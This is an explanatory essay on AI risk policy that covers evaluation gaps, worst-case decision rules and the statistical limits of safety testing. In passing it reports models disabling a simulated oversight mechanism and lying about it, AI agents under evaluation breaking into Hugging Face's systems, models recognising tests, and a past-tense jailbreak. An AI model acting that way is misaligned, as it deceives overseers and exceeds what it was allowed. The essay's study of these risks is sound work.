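# Worst-Case Reasoning and Evidence Standards in AI Risk Policy

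## Why it is hard to check what an AI model will do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI each week.

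Governments and AI companies have to decide whether a new frontier model may go on sale, to whom, and with what protections. They cannot fully check what the model can do or how it will behave, so they often use worst-case reasoning, which means basing the decision on the worst outcome that nobody can rule out. Whether this is a good approach depends largely on why models are so hard to check, and the difficulty begins with how developers make them.

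### How developers make a model

Ordinary software is a list of instructions. If a bank's program miscalculates interest, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. Frontier models have no such line because their developers build a neural network, a large web of connected simple processing units, and use a training procedure to set the strength of each connection.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train an AI model. The report is a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. First, in pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, its task is typically to predict the next word, and when it gets the word wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections,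 or "weights", to improve its predictions. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then, in post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't.

Training an AI model produces a file of billions or trillions of numbers. Nobody chose these numbers by hand, and few of them mean much alone because the network spreads what it has learned across many units. Researchers often cannot trace how a question led to a particular answer. Interpretability techniques examine a model's internal workings, but Bengio and colleagues warn that they need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. Older safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability target, but computer scientists cannot yet provide a comparable figure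 for how reliably an AI model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

Training can also teach a model the wrong goal without anyone noticing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not have told from the training scores which goal the agent had learned. The game is simple, but large models have a version of the same problem, because the aim of predicting the next word only partly overlaps with the aim of being truthful and helpful.

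### Capability, propensity and the other basic terms

Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading the numbers inside it, so people run the model and watch what happens. To do this well, they need to distinguish the model's capabilities from its propensities. A *capability* is something the model can do when someone, or the model itself, tries to make it happen. A *propensity* is what the model tends to do in the situations it actually encounters. Suppose a model refuses nearly every ordinary user who asks for a scam email, but a skilled tester gets a convincing one after a week of trying. The model has the capability to write scam emails but a low propensity to do so. The low propensity is reassuring only as long as nobody patient and ill-intentioned has access to the model.

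An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model's capabilities or propensities. To test a capability, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model problems on troubleshooting virology lab procedures, and it outperformed 94% of the human experts. To test a propensity, evaluators have given a model a checklist of nonsensical tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete.

*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep a model from causing harm. A common one is a filter that blocks questions and answers about making weapons. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, puts a model in its "High capability" class if the model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Companies mostly set these thresholds themselves, and the UN panel points out that no standard evaluation or outside verification supports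 them.

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Suppose one group of novices tries to culture a harmless bacterium with a model and the internet, while a second group has only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Uplift can be small even when the model is impressively capable. A model might answer every question in a virology exam but add little for someone who already has a search engine and lacks a laboratory.

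### The evaluation gap

AI models often behave differently in use than in tests, which limits how much we can learn from test results. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

A model can perform better on tests than in real use. Test questions leak into training data, so the model has in effect already seen them, and multiple-choice formats let it reach right answers by shortcuts. One medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions found that models with strong scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

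For policy, the more worrying error is the opposite one, in which tests make a model look safer than it is. Outside testers have reportedly found greater cyberattack ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured, after adding software that helps a model plan and use tools. Tests can also miss bad behaviour. Researchers who tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a buyer who compared only the scores would have missed the difference in reliability. A safeguard that works against one wording of a request may also fail against another. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

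No tester can try every wording, every tool and every kind of user. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes it harder to interpret a test that finds no bad behavior.

### Who knows what

The developer knows the most about a model, including what data went into it, which safety problems came up during development and how it did on internal tests. The developer may also be running a stronger model in-house than any that outsiders can use.

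Government testers see much less. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

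Researchers outside the companies usually have even less access. They can put questions to a closed model and study its answers, but they don't have its weights or training data. They also can't check the work by repeating it, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to study, but findings about them may not apply to closed models. The general public relies mainly on "system cards", in which developers summarise how they built and tested their models, and on news reports of incidents.

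Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide less defensible practices, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence. Either way, it makes safety measures harder to verify. Research has shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning dangerous biological knowledge, but an auditor who cannot see the data cannot directly confirm that the developer filtered it.

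Disclosure alone would not fix the problem. If a company opened all its files, the regulator would know as much as the developer does, but neither can interpret the billions of numbers that make up the model.

### The evidence dilemma

These gaps lead to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Models change quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

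Some current rules use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs extra risk management. This was a sensible proxy when bigger training runs were the main source of progress. Developers have since learned to raise a model's performance by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a threshold on training computation does not count that extra computation.

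Waiting for more evidence is risky because major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Some steps are also irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so evidence of danger found a year later comes too late to withdraw that model.

The UN panel returned to the dilemma in July 2026 and judged it "serious but not insurmountable". That seems right, partly because some rules impose a much smaller burden than others if the danger they address turns out not to exist. A duty to report incidents or publish test results is a fairly light burden, and it produces evidence whether or not the danger is real. A ban is a heavy one, and it may prevent the experience that would have shown the danger was not real. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures of the lighter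 kind. These measures help more with the next decision than with the present one. Bengio and colleagues, whose remit excludes policy recommendations, do not say which of the two errors is worse.

### How good the evidence is, risk by risk

The evidence is much better for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues, who used work published before December 2025, count harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks with robust empirical evidence. People use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and there are documented victims, although nobody has systematic figures on how many. In one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use their models in attacks. It remains unclear how much of any change in the number of attacks is due to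 AI, and whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

The evidence on manipulation is less settled. In experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. Cases of manipulation outside the laboratory exist, but Bengio and colleagues did not find them to be widespread.

For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence about what models can do is much stronger than the evidence about harm. Models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. To find out whether this would help someone build a weapon, researchers would ideally watch people try, but such a study could break national laws and international treaties. They instead use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier studies of how much models help people found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models. A more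 recent study found substantial help. Estimating the probability of an actual attack from these results requires modelling, because an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

The evidence was thinnest for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, and others take it seriously as a route to human extinction. When Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, the case rested on theory and laboratory studies. In one study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done, though the instruction arguably invited this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for real loss of control.

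That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, includes Yoshua Bengio's statement on the break-in. Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the panel. Researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

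This incident changes the evidence because it shows that such behaviour can occur without an experimenter staging it. It is weaker evidence for the severe scenarios, because people stopped it and the panel's default reading is that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat its uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

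Developers and governments have to decide what to do about a possible danger even when tests can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Suppose a developer has just finished a model, and its testers have not established whether it can help a novice make a weapon. The company can release the model, release it behind stronger safeguards, or hold it back, and a government can allow or forbid any of these. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because in the meantime the model is either available or it isn't.

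## What worst-case reasoning is

Worst-case reasoning means judging a danger by how bad it could be, and giving little or no weight to the probability of the worst outcome as long as nobody can rule it out. A developer or a government can reason this way when tests leave a danger unresolved.

Jeremy Waldron retells a famous example from counter-terrorism in his 2008 review of the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* for the London Review of Books. In late 2001, advisers told US vice-president Dick Cheney that a Pakistani nuclear scientist had met Osama bin Laden shortly before the September 11 attacks. Cheney reportedly answered that even if the chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda get the bomb was only one per cent, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". On this view, evidence matters only until it shows that the danger is a real possibility, so raising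 the estimate from 1% to 50% would not change the response.

### How it differs from weighing the odds

To find the expected value of a choice, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. This method can justify spending a great deal on an unlikely catastrophe. A 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to one death on average. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that such a risk deserves extremely serious attention.

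People can worry about remote catastrophes without using worst-case reasoning. If the probability of a catastrophe turned out to be a thousand times smaller, someone who goes by expected value would be willing to spend roughly a thousand times less to prevent it, while a worst-case reasoner would spend the same, because the worst outcome is as bad as before.

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, though, and sometimes nobody has any. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses the term for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

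Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. His reply seems right to me, but it leaves open how often regulators don't know the odds either.

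When nobody has probabilities, a rule that needs none is attractive, and this is the best reason to take worst-case reasoning seriously.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before its cause is scientifically certain. Many of these rules are much milder than worst-case reasoning, though people often equate the two. A standard example is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration* of 1992, which bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible.

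This rule removes one excuse for delay but does not require any particular action. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could not refuse to require safety tests merely because nobody has proved that a model can help build a weapon. It could still allow the model to be sold.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle demand action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the Rio Declaration with a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. The Wingspread version says that precautionary measures "should be taken" and that the people who propose an activity bear the burden of proof. How demanding that burden is depends on what they have to prove. A European conference on the seas went further in the 1990s and adopted worst-case reasoning in its pure form, declaring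 that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is sufficient to stop it.

Between these extremes, regulators have a good deal of choice. Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, and each has a counterpart for frontier models:

- Regulators may act without proof of harm, for instance by requiring tests.
- Regulators leave a margin of safety, for instance by requiring stronger safeguards somewhat before a model reaches the level of ability that worries them.
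- Developers must use the best available safeguards unless they can show that the model poses no appreciable risk.
- Developers must keep the model off the market unless they can show the same thing.

Sunstein considers the weak versions truistic but useful. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain. Sensible people use smoke alarms and seat belts without being certain of danger.

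Sunstein objects that the strong versions are "literally paralyzing", because regulation creates risks too. A ban on genetically modified crops may protect an ecosystem and also leave people hungry, so a rule against all uncertain dangers forbids both the crops and the ban. Similarly, releasing an AI model that is good at finding software flaws could help attackers, and withholding it could leave defenders with flaws they would otherwise have fixed. Sunstein thinks the strong versions seem to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, people feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they focus on vivid outcomes while neglecting how probable they are.

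### Testing for the worst case

Worst-case testing is a way of gathering evidence, though it sounds similar to worst-case reasoning. Testers put a model under the most dangerous conditions they consider realistic and estimate the most harm it could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by training the company's open-weight model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

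A worst-case test result is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Someone must also judge how many people would attempt the attack, what other tools they already have, and how much harm is too much. Two companies could therefore accept the same result and make opposite decisions.

Worst-case testing can weaken the argument for worst-case reasoning. It replaces guesses about how dangerous a modified model might become with an estimate, and if that estimate is low, people may no longer need to plan around the outcome they feared.

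### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have turned worst-case reasoning into exact rules. Under *maximin*, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a developer can release a model or restrict it, and the model is either harmless or dangerous. The numbers below are illustrative scores for how good each result would be.

| | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous |
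|---|---:|---:|
| Release | 10 | −1000 |
| Restrict | 4 | −20 |

The worst result of release is −1000 and the worst result of restriction is −20, so a developer who follows maximin restricts the model.

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the outcome you got and the best one you could have got. If the model is harmless, a developer who restricted it has a regret of 6, because releasing it would have scored 10 instead of 4. If the model is dangerous, a developer who released it has a regret of 980, because restricting it would have scored −20 instead of −1000. Restriction is again the choice under this rule, because its maximum regret is 6, compared with 980 for release.

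Neither calculation used a probability. To compare the options by expected value, let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Release is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, or 10 − 1010*p*. Restriction is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 4 − 24*p*. Release has the higher expected value only if 986*p* is less than 6, which means *p* must be below about 0.6%.

With these numbers, expected value also favours restriction unless danger is quite unlikely. At a 5% probability of danger, all three methods favour restriction. At 0.1%, expected value favours release, while maximin and minimax regret still favour restriction.

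The two worst-case rules can also disagree. Suppose the harmless model would cure a major disease, raising the score for releasing it from 10 to 10,000. Maximin still leads to restriction because it compares only the worst outcome of each choice. Minimax regret now leads to release, because restricting a harmless model would carry a regret of 9,996.

Maximin can even count against a precaution. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding an iron compound might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. In the worst case the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours adding the iron, because losing a lake that the treatment would have saved is the greater regret. The same reasoning applies to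 a costly AI safeguard that might fail.

### Adding another worst case

Many people in AI policy worry that restricting a model could give a rival a dangerous lead, but the first table leaves this out. We can add it as a third possibility, with a score of −100 if the developer releases its model and −1500 if it doesn't.

| | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous | Rival gains a dangerous lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
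| Release | 10 | −1000 | −100 |
| Restrict | 4 | −20 | −1500 |

The worst result of restriction is now −1500, compared with −1000 for release, so release is the maximin choice. It is also the minimax regret choice, because its maximum regret is still 980, while restriction now has a regret of 1400 in the third column.

The decision changed because someone added a column for the rival's lead, although nobody had learned anything new about the model. It would have changed in the same way if the chance of that lead were one in a million. Under expected value, such an unlikely possibility would barely move the 0.6% threshold.

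The security expert Bruce Schneier made this complaint in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), arguing that the method can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without it society could run short of power and collapse. In AI policy, those who want a model restricted and those who want it released can both cite a catastrophe that nobody can rule out. Anyone who uses these rules therefore needs a way to decide which catastrophes to include in the table.

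### Gardiner's conditions, applied to a frontier model

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered such a test in 2006. Gardiner starts with a choice between two gambles. In one you get either $100 or a bullet, and in the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks like the sensible choice. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argues that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

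1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Whether a frontier model meets the first condition depends on the danger. AI-assisted fraud already has victims, so researchers can begin to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Even there, complete ignorance is unusual, and Sunstein thinks regulators can often put the probability within a range. A range may be enough to decide. In the first table, expected value favours restriction if the probability is anywhere between 1% and 5%, and release if it is between 0.01% and 0.1%. Maximin is needed only if the range includes the 0.6% threshold, as it may well for a new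 and poorly understood model.

The second condition is hardest to meet if the proposal is to ban a model. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A filter that blocks detailed questions about making pathogens more dangerous meets the condition more easily, since it inconveniences some biologists but doesn't affect most users. The public also loses less from holding back a model when a similar one is already on sale, but holding it back then does less to stop an attacker, who can use the other model.

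A model that helped someone start a pandemic would clearly satisfy the third condition. But the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable. Once the table includes the possibility of the rival's lead, release risks −1000 and restriction risks −1500. Neither is tolerable, so someone who takes the rival seriously cannot use Gardiner's argument to justify either choice.

The remaining requirement, that outcomes be realistic, probably matters most for AI. Hopster, writing about climate policy, observes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on it despite their other disputes. But it is hard to apply because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability, which the first condition was supposed to rule out. The philosopher David Resnik partly answers this objection by arguing that a threat can be plausible because it has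 precedents or fits well with established science, even if nobody can assign it a numerical probability.

By that standard, the worry that a model could help with a biological weapon is realistic if the model outperforms virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, but not if it gets basic biology wrong. For loss of control, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a precedent for agents attacking outside systems, but a much weaker one for human extinction. The same standard applies to the claim that a restriction would give a rival a dangerous lead. Its proponents would need evidence that the restriction would put the rival ahead and that the lead would end in disaster.

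Gardiner's conditions thus give good reason to guard against specific dangers that are well supported by evidence when the safeguards impose little burden, but rarely to keep a useful model off the market altogether.

### Sunstein's objections and his narrower principle

Sunstein sees a difficulty in this result because people hardly need a special rule to know they should take a precaution that costs almost nothing and might prevent a catastrophe. Governments need help with expensive precautions, where Gardiner's second condition fails.

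Following maximin in those cases could be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. Eliminating any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin the society spends its money on the catastrophes first, and may have nothing left for the harms that are almost certain to happen. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy".

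Sunstein does, however, defend maximin against a long-standing objection from economists. They argue that it makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a worse result. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under true Knightian uncertainty, because nobody then knows whether the chance is slight.

His own advice is to ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin leads to a ban. If the country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, the ban is a mistake, and a regulator can see this without knowing any probabilities. The method does require a rough idea of how large the gains and losses are, which people also disagree about for frontier models.

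Sunstein (2006) defends a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two reasons are compatible with weighing probabilities, since they concern mistakes people make in weighing them.

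*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a separate principle for irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, it recommends that they pay to keep the option of preventing it later. A developer can do something similar by offering a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. The developer temporarily gives up some of the benefits of open release but can still withdraw the model if evidence of danger emerges.

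By 2024, Sunstein considered strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he included AI among his examples. He also wanted regulators to consider best cases, since a technology with an unknown chance of disaster may also have an unknown chance of "miracles."

### Clarke's defence of thinking in possibilities

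In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) argues that people should do more worst-case thinking. Clarke complains that modern societies have come to equate reason with probability. Thinking in probabilities means asking how likely a nuclear plant is to melt down, while thinking in possibilities means asking what happens if it does.

In an interview about the book, Clarke says that it is reasonable to ask both questions. Airline passengers know that crashes are extremely rare, and they also know what happens when a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. Clarke's other example is life insurance, which people buy even though they will probably not die today. Buying insurance shows that people will pay extra to avoid a disaster, but not that they ignore the odds. Insurers set their prices by probability, and a customer who would happily pay $30 a month may refuse to pay $3,000.

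Clarke's later article *Possibilistic thinking* (2008) presents thinking in possibilities as a complement to thinking in probabilities, useful because large disasters are too rare to provide meaningful statistics. It also proposes ways to discipline this kind of thinking. Clarke's position is very different from that of Cheney, who treated a small probability as if it were a certainty.

Clarke's approach is most convincing as a guide to preparation. *Worst Cases*, which Clarke finished before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, outlined a scenario in which the city flooded. Engineers knew how to prevent the flooding, and social scientists knew how many residents would stay behind and what they would need. Officials could have used that knowledge without agreeing on the annual probability of a flood or permanently evacuating the city. An AI developer can likewise work out who would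 cut off access to a model, and whom they would alert, if someone began using it to plan an attack. It can do this whether or not it decides to release the model.

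## Why tests can reveal a danger but not prove its absence

Developers would need worst-case reasoning less if tests could reliably rule out a danger in a new model. Tests rarely can, because a model's failure is weaker evidence about its abilities than its success. If a model finds a serious flaw in a piece of software, it can find flaws of that kind. If it finds nothing, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the instructions badly, left out a tool, stopped it too soon or picked an unsuitable task.

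### What a failed attempt leaves open

A model's test results can depend heavily on its *scaffolding*, the software around it that lets it use tools and work in steps. In an evaluation called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023, exploited only 5% of the examples of one common software flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of the examples on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

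Barnett and Thiergart (2024) draw a general lesson from this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. An evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities by showing what it can do, but it can't set an upper bound, because testers can't know whether they have drawn out the model's best performance. Somebody may later find better scaffolding or train the model a little further. The model may also learn during a task, so if it knows nearly every step of something dangerous, it may pick up the missing step from what it reads. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of.

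Elicitation has improved since 2024, but results still depend heavily on how much effort testers put in. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, capped a set of hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Shah (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI considered this limit low and had used up to 100 million tokens in experiments.

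In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to prepare. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median attempt at about 73 million tokens. Had AISI applied the limit it used in May, it would almost certainly have recorded 12 failures, even though the model can do the task.

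Even 12 successes out of 12 in a cybersecurity test gave only a lower bound on what the models could do. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better scaffolding or a human guiding the model could improve those results.

People can also read too much into a success. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one standard protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The result proves that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into that network under those conditions, but a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

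Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that testing today's models could reveal what the next ones will do. Developers hope that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear first and give them time to add safeguards, but nothing guarantees that these will come first or early enough. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, so its results alone would have given little warning of what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

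### When a failed attempt is good evidence

When a test fails to find a dangerous ability, that is some evidence that the ability is absent. The evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to find the ability if it existed.

Suppose that, before testing, experts think a model has a 30% chance of being able to help a novice with some dangerous task. Out of 100 such models, about 30 would have the ability. A thorough test that detects the ability 80% of the time would miss 6 of those 30, and it would also find nothing in the 70 models that lack the ability. So 6 of the 76 models with a clean result would be dangerous, and a clean result lowers the chance from 30% to about 8%. A weak test that detects the ability only 10% of the time would miss 27 of the 30, so a clean result would lower the chance only to about 28%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that how much to trust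 a clean result depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests for misuse by people could in principle be good enough. Testers only need to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. They can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safeguards or the ability to retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues used retraining at OpenAI. The testers' advantage shrinks if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, and it may not exist against a well-funded state.

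The standard is harder to meet for a model that acts on its own. Testers would have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the model is at using them, and nobody knows how to show that they are.

Developers have begun to state their conclusions as probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its Claude models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that they do as a limitation of its argument. This claim is more defensible than saying that the capabilities don't exist. Evaluating it requires asking how likely the company's tests were to find them.

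### What a thousand clean tests show

So far the question has been whether a model can do something at all. Propensity is about how often it does something it shouldn't, such as giving a user dangerous instructions. If we call each instance a "failure", we can use statistics to work out exactly what a series of tests without failures can show.

Let *p* be the probability of a failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

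(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
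| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

A popular model could plausibly be used a billion times, and a thousand clean tests are compatible with up to three million failures over that many uses. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million clean tests.

The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but a thousand clean tests cannot distinguish a rate of zero from one in a hundred thousand. A low rate can still matter a great deal if someone is trying to cause the failure. At 0.3% per attempt, a person who tries a thousand times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

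These calculations depend on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are independent. Suppose a company runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the model nearly always responds the same way to a given scenario. The company has run 1,000 tests but learned about as much as it would from 50, so the limit is closer to 6% than 0.3%.

The second assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of the questions in a test set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but problems in real use don't come from that set. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which even minor changes of format made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A company that tests only one format may measure the model's behavior in that format precisely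 but still misjudge how it will behave with customers.

### Setting an acceptable failure rate first

No number of tests can show that the failure rate is zero, so somebody has to decide what rate is low enough. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate, and the range of inputs to which it applies, before testing starts. Testers would then calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that limit was no higher than the acceptable rate.

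Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can't derive this number, because it expresses how much risk a society will accept. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents people tolerate to get around and still leaves some drivers unsafe.

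Setting the acceptable rate before testing means that a developer can't decide the results are good enough after seeing them, and that critics can't keep asking for proof of perfect safety.

The second stage is much harder. Aviation engineers establish their one-in-a-billion figure by reviewing the code and tracing what each part does, rather than by flying billions of hours and waiting for accidents. Nobody can review a neural network this way. Levy and Perl instead make many small random changes to an input and record the network's confidence score for its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, its shape can be used to estimate how often a change would cause an error, including errors too rare to appear in the sample.

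This approach needs fewer tests but adds an assumption that doesn't always hold. Levy and Perl report that when researchers put random typing errors into text for language models, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve. The estimates were still within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, but that margin is far too coarse to establish a rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl also use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to bound the overall error. Applied directly, it would require roughly two billion billion samples to establish that rate with 99% confidence.

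The method also excludes deliberate attacks and any inputs outside the agreed range. That may be acceptable for an automatic braking system, which is Levy and Perl's example. Users of a frontier model can type whatever they like, and some mean harm, so the exclusions cover much of what worries governments. A regulator could still adopt the first stage on its own, but it would need to specify the unit it is counting, since a rate per conversation means something different from a rate per hour of work by an AI agent.

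### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines the assumption that tests resemble real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the results don't show how it behaves in real use.

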